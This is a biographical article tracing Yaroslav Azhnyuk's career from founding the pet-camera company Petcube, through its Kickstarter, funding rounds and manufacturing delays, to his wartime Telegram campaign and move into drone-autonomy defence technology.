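# Yaroslav Azhnyuk: a career from Petcube to The Fourth Law

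## Kyiv education, first businesses and the founding of Petcube, to 2013

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, born in Kyiv in 1989, is a Ukrainian entrepreneur who makes cameras and guidance systems for military drones. In 2012 he and two partners started Petcube, whose internet-connected cameras let people watch, talk to and play with their pets remotely. He was its chief executive until 2022 and lived in San Francisco for much of that time. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine he stopped running Petcube day to day, and in 2023 he founded The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company whose software and hardware let drones steer themselves for part of a flight. The company merged at the start of December 2026 with Odd Systems, a thermal-camera maker he had also co-founded. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *The Fourth Law та Odd Systems об'єдналися в єдину компанію* (2026), he is founder and chief executive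 of the merged company, which keeps the name The Fourth Law.

His career spans two industries, each with its own terms. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. An autonomy module is an onboard computer, with its software, that does part of the pilot's work. With an early kind, which Azhnyuk described in the Latent Space podcast episode *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones*, the pilot picks a target and the drone steers itself over roughly the last 500 metres. An accelerator is a programme that gives young companies money, training and contacts in return for a share of ownership. A seed round is a startup's first sale of shares to investors, and the Series A is the next, larger sale.

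Journalists covered Petcube from the spring of 2013, and the figures for its first fundraising campaign are public. But for most of what Azhnyuk did before 2012, the only source is Azhnyuk himself.

### Studies and first ventures

Azhnyuk studied applied mathematics at Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, according to *Ukrainians' potential for doing business is in their DNA* (2019), a profile and interview by Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform. In his CV on the mentoring site Mentory, *Ярослав Ажнюк*, he lists the years as 2005 to 2011, about as long as a Ukrainian bachelor's and master's degree took together. The CV dates from mid-2022, based on the running totals of time beside his jobs.

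His CV lists the degree as a Master of Computer Applications, while UTomorrow's speaker biography, *Yaroslav Azhnyuk*, lists a master's in computer science from the faculty of applied mathematics. These may well be two English translations of one Ukrainian title, though neither text includes the original. He did not take the military training that Ukrainian students commonly took alongside a civilian degree. On the Latent Space podcast, he called that an unusual choice and said he had never expected to have anything to do with a war.

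He started his first two ventures in 2008, while still a student. In March, according to his CV, he became managing director of Internet Initiatives, a non-profit that promoted the internet and new media in Ukraine and helped other non-profits use them. UTomorrow's biography describes the organisation's purpose as digital literacy. He lists the post as running until October 2018, well into his years at Petcube, but gives no projects, staff or results, so it is hard to tell how active the organisation was for most of that decade.

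In August 2008 Azhnyuk started SM Digital, a small social-media advertising agency. Prodigi, a larger Kyiv digital agency, bought it in December 2010, and he stayed on as head of social-media marketing until July 2012. He says Prodigi was Ukraine's largest digital agency by revenue at the time. He lists Microsoft, Unilever, Kraft Foods and the Ukrainian mobile operator Kyivstar among his department's clients, and says it won two golds at a Ukrainian advertising festival in 2012.

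None of this has independent support. Searches turn up no outside record of SM Digital, its sale or Internet Initiatives, and Azhnyuk has given no price for the agency. Ukrinform mentioned an internet marketing company and a public organisation that he founded as a student, but it named neither, and the mention came in the introduction to an interview with him. The CV lists him as the owner of SM Digital and the speaker biography as a co-founder, so it is unclear whether he had a partner. The sequence of jobs is plausible and nothing contradicts it. By this account, in the summer of 2012 he could offer a hardware startup about four years' experience of selling consumer brands online, but he listed no experience of making a physical product.

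### A camera for a restless dog

Alex Neskin, a Kyiv programmer and robotics enthusiast, built the device that became Petcube. His chihuahua, Rocky, barked when left alone and annoyed the neighbours. According to The Next Web's *Life after Kickstarter* (2014), in the spring of 2012 Neskin fitted a laser pointer to a webcam on a small tripod and connected it to an Arduino, a cheap circuit board that hobbyists use to control motors and sensors. In the company's launch release, *Stay Closer to your Pet with Petcube, Now Available for Pre-Order* (Baranskyi, 2013), Neskin says he first built a webcam he could steer remotely to find out what Rocky did all day, and saw the dog sitting by the door, barking at whoever walked past. He then added the laser so that he could move a red dot around the room from work for Rocky to chase.

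Others had already had the idea. *WebCatting*, Be'er's student project at New York University from about 2010, combined a webcam, an Arduino and a motorised laser pointer so that people could play with a cat through a web page. Neskin's prototype used much the same parts. If The Kyiv Independent's *The story behind Petcube, the Ukrainian-founded, multimillion-dollar pet tech company* is right about the market at the time, nobody had yet sold such a device.

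Azhnyuk, a former colleague of Neskin's, joined at that point as chief executive, and Neskin became chief technology officer. Andrey Klen joined as designer, according to Ukrinform when the team began turning the home-made device into a prototype for mass production. The founders' division of labour shows in coverage from 2013 and 2014, in which Neskin talked about components, code and factories, and Azhnyuk about the market and the company. The launch release lists Azhnyuk as the press contact, with his own telephone number.

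Later writers have tended to merge these roles. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) introduces Azhnyuk as the entrepreneur "behind Petcube", which fits his ten years in charge but understates Neskin's role. But in the company's first announcement, *Petcube Announces a Gadget to Play With Pets Remotely*, Baranskyi called Neskin the original inventor and reported that he had made the device for his own dog and only later thought of it as a business.

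Sources give two founding dates for Petcube. Kyiv Post's *Yaroslav Azhnyuk*, a profile published when he was in his late twenties, gives 2012, as does TechUkraine's *Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a President and a Chairman of the Board at PetCube* (2022). The prototype and the team date from that year. Azhnyuk counts his time as chief executive from August 2012, the month after he left Prodigi, and the launch release of September 2013 mentions more than a year of work. The later date is 16 July 2013, when the founders registered Petcube, Inc. as an American corporation.

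The founders had practical reasons to incorporate that summer. They were about to enter an accelerator, which takes shares in a company and so needs one that can issue them. Ten weeks later they began a crowdfunding campaign, and Kicktraq's *Petcube*, a page of tracking data for it, lists Petcube, Inc. of San Francisco as the project's creator.

### Software and the pet business

Azhnyuk has often explained why he thought a laser on a tripod could grow into a large company. He traces the reasoning to "Why Software Is Eating the World", a 2011 *Wall Street Journal* essay by the American investor Marc Andreessen, who argued that software, the internet and mobile technology would remake one industry after another. Azhnyuk told Ukrinform that he and his partners found that this had not happened in pet products, and that no brand there had the kind of loyalty that Nike had in clothing or Apple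 in electronics. He told Sifted, a publication that covers European startups, that software had not even begun to "nibble" at the pet world.

Petcube's founders saw the camera mainly as a way into a larger business. In 2012, when most people were getting smartphones, they asked what a smartphone for a pet would look like. Their answer was a device through which the animal went online. If millions of animals were online, the company would have a steady stream of information about them, and other businesses could sell services on top of it, as they had on top of Facebook and Google.

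It is unclear how much of this the founders had in mind in 2012 and how much Azhnyuk worked out afterwards. The link to Andreessen rests on interviews he gave years later, when the company was already selling devices and had reason to present itself as more than a camera maker. The first announcement, in spring 2013, already described owners sharing access with friends or opening a device to the public for a limited time, and people without pets playing with animals in shelters. In March 2014 Azhnyuk told The Next Web that the app was the priority and would become a social network for pet owners. The idea of a network therefore dates from about the time of the first announcement, while the plans to analyse animal behaviour and build an "operating system" for pets come from the later interviews.

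The same announcement also justified the product more simply, on the grounds that ordinary remote cameras only let owners look and that pet sitters were expensive. The founders targeted the US market from the beginning.

### Shenzhen

The team showed a prototype at Seedcamp Week, a startup event in Berlin, and began collecting preorders through its website. Petcube was in pre-production when Popular Science covered it that May in *Internet-Enabled Laser Pointer Lets You Play With Your Pet From Anywhere* (2013). None of the three founders had mass-produced anything, so they went to China to learn how.

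They joined HAX, then spelled HAXLR8R, a hardware startup accelerator in Shenzhen, the centre of the Chinese electronics industry. It offered seed money, mentors and help in dealing with factories and suppliers. The makers of a robotic cat toy, who also went through the programme, described it in Illinois ECE's *ECE alums crowdfunding the first artificially intelligent cat toy* as a crash course in prototyping for manufacture. Unlike a prototype, which only has to work once, a product has to be assembled in thousands of copies from parts that a supplier can deliver at a known price. Changing the design late costs money that a software company would not have to spend.

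HAX lists Petcube as "HAX 03", a member of its third group of companies. Evidence from the time indicates that the founders joined the accelerator in late July 2013, before their Kickstarter campaign, not after it as Sifted reports. The launch release of 24 September describes the previous two months as spent with the accelerator, and The Next Web also reports that the founders enrolled two months before the campaign. They were still in Shenzhen in October, when a reporter found Azhnyuk in the HAX office.

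Azhnyuk later said that the mentors had saved the team from many mistakes. Neskin remembered the four months in China as very hard, because few people at the factories spoke English and the interpreters often said they understood when they did not. The founders finished the design there and began talks with manufacturers, but they left without a production deal that satisfied them.

### The Kickstarter campaign

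On 24 September 2013 Petcube opened a campaign on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to projects, usually in return for the finished product. Petcube would receive the money only if pledges reached its goal of $100,000. Backers could order a cube for as little as $99, compared with an expected shop price of $199, with delivery estimated for May 2014.

The campaign raised half its goal within 33 hours and all of it within six days (Engadget, *Petcube will let you play with your furry friend via iOS app*, 2013). The company then set further targets to encourage more pledges. Baranskyi announced them in *Petcube Hits $100k Funding Goal in 6 Days* (2013): $150,000 would add phone alerts for barking and other loud noises, $200,000 a mode in which the laser moved by itself, and $250,000 motion detection. The campaign had still not reached the last target on 4 November, the day before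 it closed, but the final total exceeded it by just over $1,000.

| The 2013 campaign, from Kicktraq's data | |
|---|---|
| Dates | 24 September to 5 November 2013 |
| Goal | $100,000 |
| Raised | $251,225 |
| Backers | 1,758 |
| Average pledge | $143 |

These are the best-documented numbers in Azhnyuk's career up to that point because they come from Kicktraq, an outside service that tracks Kickstarter projects. Ukrinform later wrote that the project required $250,000, mistaking the amount raised for the goal. During the campaign, Petcube announced that it had become the most successful crowdfunded pet product, and The Kyiv Independent later repeated the claim.

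The $251,225 that backers pledged was mostly advance payment for a camera that no factory had yet made. Backers received no shares, unlike the investors who later put more than $24 million into Petcube. The company therefore owed nearly every backer a device, which it had to build and ship for less than the backer had paid. Azhnyuk said in the launch release that the money would help pay for the first batch. TheAI campaign showed demand for the camera, since 1,758 people had paid for something they had seen only on a screen, but it didn't show whether Petcube could manufacture it.

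Azhnyuk was too confident when he said in the release that Petcube had gone from an early prototype to a "manufacturing-ready device" in four months. In March 2014 the team had only one prototype, which it kept mostly at the office for testing, and The Kyiv Independent later reported that the founders had finished the campaign with no idea how to produce the cube at scale. In November The Next Web (2014) reported a delay of about six months, and the cameras reached backers shortly before Christmas.

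## Leading Petcube from San Francisco and Kyiv, 2014 to 2021

Azhnyuk moved to the United States in early January 2014 to open an office for Petcube, two months after the Kickstarter campaign closed. He left Kyiv during the Maidan protests, which had begun in November 2013 and ended in February with the fall of President Viktor Yanukovych. He told Ukrinform in 2019 that he had joined the protests only briefly, in December, after a group of students were beaten. From America he followed the news so closely that he could not sleep or work, while about 15 colleagues in Kyiv worked at the office by day and spent their nights on the Maidan. He wondered whether to go back but stayed, he said, because a company that three men from Kyiv had built without stealing or privatising anything could be a model for other Ukrainians.

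He sounded calmer in March 2014, when he told The Next Web that the turmoil barely affected Petcube's work because it was an American company, and that the team was too busy to read the news except at night. Customers were waiting for their cameras, so he had reason to sound unworried. But he was already saying that he wanted the business to be an example to Ukrainian inventors who had not thought globally, so at least that motive dates from the time.

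None of the accounts cited here gives the date Azhnyuk left San Francisco. In 2019 he said he had spent most of his time in the US since the move, while UTomorrow's undated biography describes him as dividing his time between San Francisco and Kyiv. The Kyiv Independent reported that Petcube switched to remote work during the pandemic, so he likely left in 2020.

### Six months late

The founders had promised the first cameras for May 2014. They could not agree terms with factories in Shenzhen, so they signed with a European company that would deal with a Chinese factory for them. The Kyiv Independent describes a Ukrainian partner with experience of manufacturing in China, which was probably the same company.

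The first delay came that spring. Baranskyi told backers in *Petcube announces new shipping dates* that the small motors that aimed the laser were noisy and unreliable. Petcube's engineers replaced them with a magnetic mechanism in which the laser stayed still and two moving mirrors steered the beam, which took an extra month. The processor caused more trouble, because contractors had supplied inaccurate technical data and the team had no working software for compressing video on the chip. The engineers could not settle the hardware until the software worked, and they could not order moulds for the plastic parts until they had settled the hardware. Petcube moved the date to late summer.

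Then suppliers raised their prices for almost every part, and the team spent weeks reworking the parts list to avoid dropping features. The engineers spent another month tuning the laser mechanism, since they could not change a part once they had made its mould, and they considered about 20 cameras before choosing one. The magnetic coils overheated, which took two more weeks to fix. Baranskyi's *Petcube shares its progress, announces shipping delay* gave October as the new shipping date.

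In August a manufacturing partner told Petcube that the subcontractor making the moulds had gone bankrupt, that the subcontractor's executive was under arrest for fraud, and that two of Petcube's moulds had been confiscated. The factory ran extra night shifts to catch up. In October, just before mass production, the maker of the camera modules also went bankrupt. In *Getting there*, Baranskyi gave the end of November as the new date. Klen later told The Kyiv Independent that a factory executive had lost some of the tools in a game of mahjong, which may be a more colourful version of the August story.

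Kyiv Post read backers' comments on Kickstarter that October and found most of them supportive despite the delay. The harshest came from a backer of 29 projects, who wrote that "you always need a plan B and probably C". Late delivery was common on Kickstarter, but Petcube's delay was still long. CNN looked at 50 of the best-funded projects in 2012 and found a median delay of two months among those that had shipped.

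Petcube began shipping the camera on 18 November 2014 and put it on general sale the same day for $199. In The Next Web's *Petcube to start shipping its crowdfunded pet camera in time for Christmas* (2014), Azhnyuk said the first run was much bigger than the number of Kickstarter orders. Not every backer had a camera by Christmas. In *Moving forward*, an update from early 2015, Baranskyi admitted that many packages were still on their way and that some extra features promised during the campaign were unfinished. Some owners had Wi-Fi faults, and the support team was too small to answer everyone promptly.

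Android users had to wait longer. In November, The Next Web had described an app for both iPhone and Android, but in the new year Petcube was still apologising for the missing Android version. Its developers had struggled to make live video work on so many different phones and hoped to finish by the end of the month.

Azhnyuk discussed this period in May 2016, in Valley Talks' *Sometimes we were really close to giving up*. The title quotes him on an earlier time, the 14 months of preparation before the Kickstarter campaign, which he had expected to take three or four months. According to the programme's introduction, Petcube almost died after the campaign. Azhnyuk placed the "tough moment" in the spring of 2014, when he tried and failed to raise money from investors, just as the founders realised they would ship late. He said he was "very ashamed" of the delay, and advised other founders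 never to build a business that could survive only with investors' money.

### Investors and Y Combinator

Petcube was shipping cameras by the time it closed its seed round. It sought $1.5 million in the autumn of 2014 and announced in March 2015 that it had raised $1.1 million, according to Ukraine Digital News' *Petcube raises $1.1 million to let owners interact with pets remotely* (2015). AVentures Capital, a Ukrainian fund, and Almaz Capital, an international fund with Russian origins, led the round. The other investors included SOSVentures, the firm behind the HAX accelerator; David Michaels, a co-founder of the personal-finance service Mint.com; and Nick Bilogorskiy, formerly chief malware researcher at Facebook. InVenture's *Petcube startup raised $1.1 million from venture funds Almaz Capital and AVentures* reports that the company had earlier raised $70,000 from angel investors.

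AVentures' managing partner expected a Series A within a year, but it took more than two and a half years. In the meantime, Azhnyuk took the company through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley accelerator, in its winter 2016 class. That February, Petcube raised another $2.6 million from Almaz, AVentures and Y Combinator. InVenture's *Petcube Raises $2.6 Million Funding Round* also covers the hiring of two American executives. The $10 million Series A followed in October 2017, from the same three firms and some smaller investors.

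| Date | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2015 | $70,000 | Angel investors |
| March 2015 | $1.1 million | AVentures, Almaz, SOSVentures, Michaels, Bilogorskiy |
| February 2016 | $2.6 million | Almaz, AVentures, Y Combinator |
| October 2017 | $10 million | Almaz, AVentures, Y Combinator |
| **Total** | **$13.77 million** | |

Petcube's own announcement, *Petcube Raises $10 Million in Series A Funding* (Wells, 2017), gives a total of $14 million, which is the same sum rounded up. Ukrinform's "more than $14 million" is correct only if it includes the $251,225 from Kickstarter and an $18,500 grant that Petcube won at a Kyiv conference in 2014. Those bring the total to about $14.04 million, but Petcube issued no shares in return for either.

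Later reports put Petcube's total funding about $10 million above the roughly $14 million that the public record accounts for. The Kyiv Independent reports more than $24 million in investment, and Sifted reports a Series A of $25 million over 2017 and 2018. Sifted's figure is probably the total for all rounds, since a Series A of that size would bring the total to nearly $29 million. Azhnyuk told AIN.UA (2019) that he had discussed a $20 million round with investors but had nothing to announce. The startup database Dealroom lists several further rounds without amounts, some of them convertible loans, which lenders can exchange for shares. These rounds could account for the difference.

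Hardware companies struggled to raise money in those years. Google bought Nest, a maker of smart thermostats, for $3.2 billion in 2014, but investors soon found that consumers would spend less on smart-home devices than they had hoped. Azhnyuk told Sifted that he spoke to about 600 investors in the two years before the Series A, with six or seven meetings a day, and that every other week another hardware company he knew went bankrupt. He advised people against starting a first hardware company.

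He credited Y Combinator with connections and with teaching the founders to be more effective entrepreneurs. The AVentures fund put in $1.5 million of its own over three investments and helped raise more than $9 million from others, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Petcube raises another $10 mln investment*. That would be about two-thirds of all the money Petcube had raised by then, though the release does not explain how AVentures helped.

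### Cameras, shops and image recognition

The first Petcube Camera was a four-inch cube with a wide-angle lens, a microphone, a speaker and the laser, which owners aimed by dragging a finger across a phone screen. The app included the public sharing planned in 2013, and Petcube gave animal shelters free cameras for it. When a *Mercury News* reporter tried the public cameras on a working day, many of the pets were asleep or out of sight (Kendall (2016), in *Petcube, the Skype for Fido*).

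In July 2016 Petcube returned to Kickstarter with two new models and a goal of $200,000. Petcube Play was a redesign of the laser camera, with a planned retail price of $199. Petcube Bites, at $249, threw treats when the owner tapped the app and could reorder them from Amazon when it ran low. Bites went on general sale on 20 July 2017, according to Petcube's announcement.

Bites was a late entry, since Petzila of San Jose already sold a treat-dispensing camera with a speaker for about $170. Petzila had raised more than $5 million in December 2015. Azhnyuk nevertheless told Ukraine Digital News, in *Ukrainian-American startup raises $2.6 million*, that no competitor of significant size let owners talk to and play with their pets. Petcube's laser set it apart, but Petzila's customers could already talk to a dog and reward it from a phone.

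In June 2017, Petcube bought the Canadian startup PetBot, which also made treat cameras, for an undisclosed price. It acquired PetBot's technology and hired its founder, Misko Dzamba, as principal engineer. The purpose was to gain expertise in artificial intelligence, according to Ukraine Digital News' *Connected pet startup Petcube acquires Canadian pet monitor maker PetBot*. Azhnyuk later said that Dzamba, working alone on evenings and weekends, had done what took about ten people at Petcube two years (dev.ua's *Azhnyuk remembered how, together with Andrey Karpaty, he roasted almonds*). Dzamba stayed at Petcube for about four years.

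Petcube planned to learn from the video its cameras collected. In 2018 it launched a feature it called behavioural diagnostics, which used neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) to recognise cats, dogs and people on video and to tell barking from meowing. Petcube Care subscribers could then get alerts about particular events, as well as stored video. Mozilla's *Petcube Play 2 & Bites 2* (2020), a privacy review of the next models, described AI that could tell a pet from a human, but it quoted Petcube's description and gave no test results.

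Recognising an animal is much easier than noticing that it is ill. Azhnyuk said in March 2019 that the software would soon detect abnormal behaviour, and told Sifted that pets might "speak to us" within five years. About five years after the first prediction, Petcube was still training a model to spot vomiting and unusual tail-wagging.

Petcube still made most of its income from selling cameras, and for some years it sold many of them in shops. Best Buy, Nordstrom and Brookstone stocked the first model, and by Petcube's account all three sold out of it before Christmas 2015. The company reported that its cameras were in 2,500 shops in June 2017 and in more than 5,000 across 18 countries that October. It later pulled out of shops. Azhnyuk told Sifted that a product needed prominent placement to sell well there, and that Petcube could not match what Google and Amazon spent on it. By the time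 the pandemic closed shops in 2020, Petcube was selling almost entirely online.

In the January 2019 interview, he described the previous year as one of "optimizing", with staff changes and little growth in a company of about 70 people. The founders later told Mind, in *For the tamed ones* (2023), that 2018 and 2019 had been their hardest years, with lay-offs, several reorganisations and fundraising setbacks. Petcube became profitable in the second quarter of 2020.

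### The forecast of 40 million households

When Petcube announced its Series A in October 2017, Azhnyuk predicted that nearly 40 million American households with pets would use a connected pet device within five years. He called that half of the US pet population. The forecast covered every brand and presumably every kind of device, including tracking collars and automatic feeders, so it cannot be checked against Petcube's sales alone. No count of American households with such devices in 2022 has been found.

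Petcube's sales show how much the forecast depended on other companies. By about 2024 Petcube had sold nearly a million products worldwide, and the US made up 80 per cent of sales. If that share held throughout, Americans had bought about 800,000, some of them as replacements or second cameras. That is 2 per cent of the forecast 40 million, and Petcube called itself the leader in its category. The forecast looks far too high, though it remains untested.

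### Sales and valuation

| Date | Petcube's sales, by its own account |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | 20,000 cameras |
| October 2017 | More than 100,000 device owners |
| January 2019 | "Hundreds of thousands" of devices |
| About 2024 | Nearly 1 million products |

The company did not publish its revenue. Azhnyuk declined to give exact sales figures in 2019 but said the first model had sold up to 50,000 units.

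Forbes valued Petcube at $36 million to $50 million in 2021, according to TechUkraine's *Petcube Founder Shifts Focus to Military Tech, Launching Two Startups*. Dealroom's estimate for October 2017 was €36 million to €55 million, so on these figures the company gained no value in four years, though it had become profitable. Both are outside estimates, and nobody is known to have bought the company or a large stake at such a price. In 2019, Azhnyuk thought Amazon might want to buy Petcube and said he had a duty to shareholders to consider any offer.

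### O0 and Fuelfinance

Azhnyuk's two side businesses grew out of Petcube. The first was O0, also called Ozero Design, a studio that designs products, apps and brands for other companies. He dates it to February 2019 in his Mentory CV and describes its founders as the team behind Petcube's design. Mindsparkle Mag's *O0* (2026), an interview with its general manager Illia Krupenikov, puts the start about a year later, with a team of four. By 2026 the studio had about 50 people and listed Google, Microsoft and Toyota among its clients. Azhnyuk says in dev.ua's *Yaroslav Azhnyuk's startup Ozero Design showed the design of an onboard interface* that it has won 16 Red Dot design awards.

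In 2020, Petcube became a client of Fuelfinance, which prepares budgets and financial reports for small companies using its own software and staff. Alyona Mysko had founded it in 2019 as Fuel Finance. Azhnyuk told TechUkraine that for Petcube's first seven years he had hired people to handle its finances and supervised them without really understanding the subject. Mysko took him on as a consultant and said that Fuelfinance's income tripled over the next year. He brought in customers and suggested product changes, but her figures don't show how much of the growth was due to him, since such a young company might have grown quickly anyway.

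In December 2021, Azhnyuk became a partner in Fuelfinance and received the title of co-founder, on undisclosed terms. His CV lists October 2020 as his starting date, which probably includes his time as a consultant. Fuelfinance later raised $1 million from investors including Markus Villig, founder of the ride-hailing company Bolt, according to AIN.Capital's *Ukrainian-American Fuelfinance raises $1M to develop startup-focused financial planning software* (2023). Azhnyuk's role in both businesses was strategic. Petcube was still his main responsibility at the end of 2021, according to AIN.UA's *Yaroslav Azhnyuk joins Fuel Finance as a partner and co-founder* (2021).

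## From Petcube to the war effort, 2022 to 2023

Azhnyuk landed in Kyiv at about 11 p.m. on 23 February 2022, on what he thinks was one of the last passenger flights into the city. His taxi driver told him he was crazy to come when everyone was leaving, and Azhnyuk answered that nothing would happen. The bombing began about eight hours later. He told Latent Space that his family had planned for this. They packed the car, filled emptied screen-wash containers with diesel because petrol stations were running dry, and drove west for 17 hours.

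He says he decided that day to fight back with everything he could, but did not yet think of making weapons. For most of the next two years, his war work did not involve weapons.

### Lobbying and Spend With Ukraine

One of Azhnyuk's early causes was lend-lease, a proposed American law that would make it easier for the president to lend or lease arms to Ukraine. He says he and others wrote to members of both houses of Congress to ask for their votes. The act became law in May 2022 but, in his words, "didn't actually work as expected". The US sent its weapons by other routes and let the act lapse in 2023 without using it. His influence was probably slight, since Congress passed the act almost unanimously. He has not named anyone he approached, and in autumn 2022 he told TechUkraine that entrepreneur friends of his were using their American connections to talk to members of Congress.

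Those conversations followed from "Keyboard resistance", his open call to Ukrainians who had a keyboard but no rifle. He asked them to tell people abroad what was happening around them and to press foreign politicians for what Ukraine needed. He acknowledged that many similar efforts were under way and did not say how many people took part in his.

Azhnyuk and Andrey Klen launched Spend With Ukraine in April 2022. The website shows foreign shoppers goods and services from Ukrainian companies, from clothes and electronics to the fitness app BetterMe, on the reasoning that buying from these companies helps the country keep fighting. After about half a year, Azhnyuk said that it had reached millions of people and brought tens of thousands of clicks, with some confirmed purchases. These are his own figures, and he did not say how much the purchases were worth. Online shops usually sell to a few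 visitors in every hundred, so tens of thousands of clicks would mean hundreds or low thousands of orders. He listed the BBC, the Guardian and CNN among the media that had covered the site, and this publicity may have been worth more to the companies than the sales.

Petcube's logistics team ran the company's volunteer work in Ukraine, and employees could donate part of their salaries to a fund that bought what military units requested.

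### Handing over Petcube

Azhnyuk stepped down as Petcube's chief executive in autumn 2022. His successor, Anastasia Kukhar, had joined as sales director about a year and a half earlier. Petcube announced that he would become president and remain chairman of the board, and that he expected to be "pretty hands-on" in helping her lead the team.

A couple of months before the invasion, Petcube's managers started planning a second-in-command for each critical job, so that the company could carry on if it suddenly lost someone. Kukhar was being prepared as the chief executive's deputy when the war sped up the process. Azhnyuk said he left because he wanted a break after ten years and had been looking for a successor for some time. He called the war the tipping point, and said it made him feel he could do more for Ukraine if he weren't handling Petcube's daily business.

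In the same announcement, Petcube said he was seriously considering defence projects. His interest in defence therefore dates from 2022, although he usually says he decided to make weapons in 2023. Some journalists missed the change of job, and AIN still introduced him as Petcube's chief executive in a 2024 interview.

President Volodymyr Zelensky awarded Azhnyuk the Order of Merit, third grade, the lowest of its three grades, that same autumn, probably in October. TechUkraine gives that month in the introduction to its interview with him, but the interviewer says the award came "last month", which would mean September if they spoke in October. Azhnyuk said in the interview that Ukraine had been resisting for eight months, which places the conversation between late October and late November. A November conversation would be consistent with an October award. Searches have found no presidential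 decree naming him, so the exact day is unknown. He said he accepted the award on behalf of his teams at Petcube, O0 and Spend With Ukraine.

### Kremlingram

In March 2023 Azhnyuk began a public campaign about Telegram, a messaging app founded by the Russian entrepreneur Pavel Durov. The share of Ukrainians who used it for news had risen from 20 per cent in 2021 to 72 per cent in 2023, according to a USAID-Internews survey cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Is Telegram, Ukraine's most popular messenger app, a Russian Trojan horse?*. In an opinion article, *Why doesn't Ukraine restrict use of the Russian Telegram app?*, Azhnyuk pointed out that European governments were ordering officials to delete the Chinese app TikTok while Ukraine's media hardly discussed Telegram. Journalists, IT specialists and officials joined him in a group chat, and in autumn 2023 they opened a website under the name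 Kremlingram. He says that nobody invested money in it at the start and that Nazar Tokar led the later work.

Azhnyuk warned of two dangers. The first was propaganda, because anyone can run a Telegram channel anonymously and without moderation. Good evidence supports this warning. In 2021 Ukraine's security service identified a network of channels that it said Russian intelligence controlled, and two of them later grew from just over 100,000 subscribers to more than a million.

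The second danger was that Russian intelligence could read Ukrainians' messages. Telegram offers end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, but does not use it by default, so the company could in principle read ordinary chats on its servers. Azhnyuk overstated this when he wrote that messages were "unencrypted", since Telegram encrypts even ordinary chats on the way to its servers.

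Azhnyuk's case that Russia might have access was circumstantial. Russia's communications regulator stopped trying to block Telegram in June 2020, citing Durov's willingness to fight extremism, and a year later Vladimir Putin praised the company's cooperation. Telegram had raised money from Russian oligarchs and the state bank VTB, and in 2021 it blocked a voting guide run by supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Azhnyuk also quoted a 2011 letter, published by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta, in which Durov apparently told a Kremlin official that his earlier social network, VKontakte, had given the FSB, Russia's security service, data on thousands of users. If genuine, the letter damages Durov, but it predates Telegram by two years.

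In February 2023 Kremlingram also received an anonymous email with what looked like records of more than 120 border crossings by Durov, who had presented himself as an exile unable to return to Russia. Azhnyuk's group asked journalists, activists and intelligence contacts in several countries to confirm the records. None could, and he began to suspect disinformation. In August 2024 the Russian outlet Meduza reported a large leak of FSB border data that matched. In *Examining Telegram founder Pavel Durov's alleged ties to the Kremlin*, Azhnyuk conceded that both leaks were anonymous and might have come from the same source. Even if the records are accurate and Durov misled people about his travels, they don't show who can read Telegram's messages.

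Telegram denied any ties to the Russian authorities and published a reply to the first article. According to Azhnyuk, someone then contacted him on behalf of a company vice-president and offered a meeting with Durov in Dubai, but the exchange ended when he suggested a video call first.

He admitted to AIN that "we cannot know for certain" how much access Russia had. He answered the objection that such spying would already have come to light, saying the FSB would do everything to hide such a valuable source. That is plausible, but it also means a lack of evidence can never count against his theory. His argument about risk is stronger because it doesn't depend on proof of spying. Soldiers and officials have the app on their phones, so even a small chance of Russian access could justify removing it.

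Azhnyuk opposed blocking Telegram overnight, although he had supported Ukraine's 2017 ban on VKontakte. By 2024 volunteers were raising money for drones on Telegram, and government bodies were using it for announcements. The Star's *Ukraine asks if Telegram, its favourite app, is a sleeper agent* (2024) describes Telegram as a lifeline that carried warnings of attacks and helped communities organise food and medical aid. A sudden block would have cut off all of this before people had an alternative. He proposed that officials and well-known users move first, and that news organisations publish on other platforms ten minutes before posting to Telegram. He expected legal restrictions to follow in stages.

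Ukraine has since restricted Telegram without blocking it entirely. In April 2024 the national broadcasting council urged state bodies and officials to stop using it, as Hodunova (2024) reported in *Ukraine's TV, radio-broadcasting body urges government not to use Telegram*. That September the authorities restricted it on official devices. Сизов (2026), in *Telegram стикається з проблемами по всьому світу*, still listed this as Ukraine's policy in June 2026. Officials were still debating a full block that month. Nebytov, of the National Police, argued that a block would not permanently stop Russian intelligence from recruiting Ukrainians, according to РБК-Україна's *Блокування Telegram в Україні*. Ukraine's restrictions are close to the gradual approach Azhnyuk wanted, though there is no evidence that Kremlingram brought them about.

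Russia also turned against Telegram. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, treats a deal between Durov and the FSB as a rumour and dates the new pressure on the app to early 2025. According to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *The Kremlin Shuts Down Telegram*, Russia has since banned the app and is promoting a state-backed messenger called Max, and there were reports in March 2026 that commanders had forbidden Russian troops to use Telegram. The ban makes it hard to accept Azhnyuk's description of Telegram as "controlled" by Russians. It does not rule out that Russian intelligence could read some Ukrainian messages, because it doesn't affect Ukrainians' use of the app.

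### Brave1 and D3

Azhnyuk also says that "we helped start" Brave1 and D3, which support Ukrainian weapons developers. Brave1 is the government's defence-technology cluster, which connects developers with the military and funding. D3 is an investment fund associated with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

Azhnyuk is the only source for both claims. He made them in passing on the Latent Space podcast in 2026 and did not explain who "we" were or what the help involved. He did not claim to have founded either one. He credited Schmidt with starting or co-starting D3, and Brave1 is a government body. In the 2024 AIN interview, he mentioned Brave1 only as an organisation his companies cooperated with.

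### The decision to make weapons

By 2023 Azhnyuk expected the war to last much longer and thought a new arms race was coming, centred on drones. He was most interested in how much of what a drone can do depends on software. If a drone carries a computer, its maker can improve it by loading a new program, without rebuilding the aircraft. He compared this to giving every Roman legionary a new helmet overnight, and said it had never been possible in the history of war.

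That is an exaggeration, because the US Army sent corrected software to its Patriot missile batteries during the Gulf War of 1991. The newer prospect was updating cheap weapons that armies use in enormous numbers. Such updates still have to work outside the laboratory, and Azhnyuk said on the podcast that a prototype is very far from something ready for millions of drones.

He decided to do what he knew best and start a technology company to make Ukraine and "the free world" easier to defend. TechUkraine's *Petcube Founder Shifts Focus to Military Tech* dates his move into defence innovation to November 2023, about a year after he handed over Petcube.

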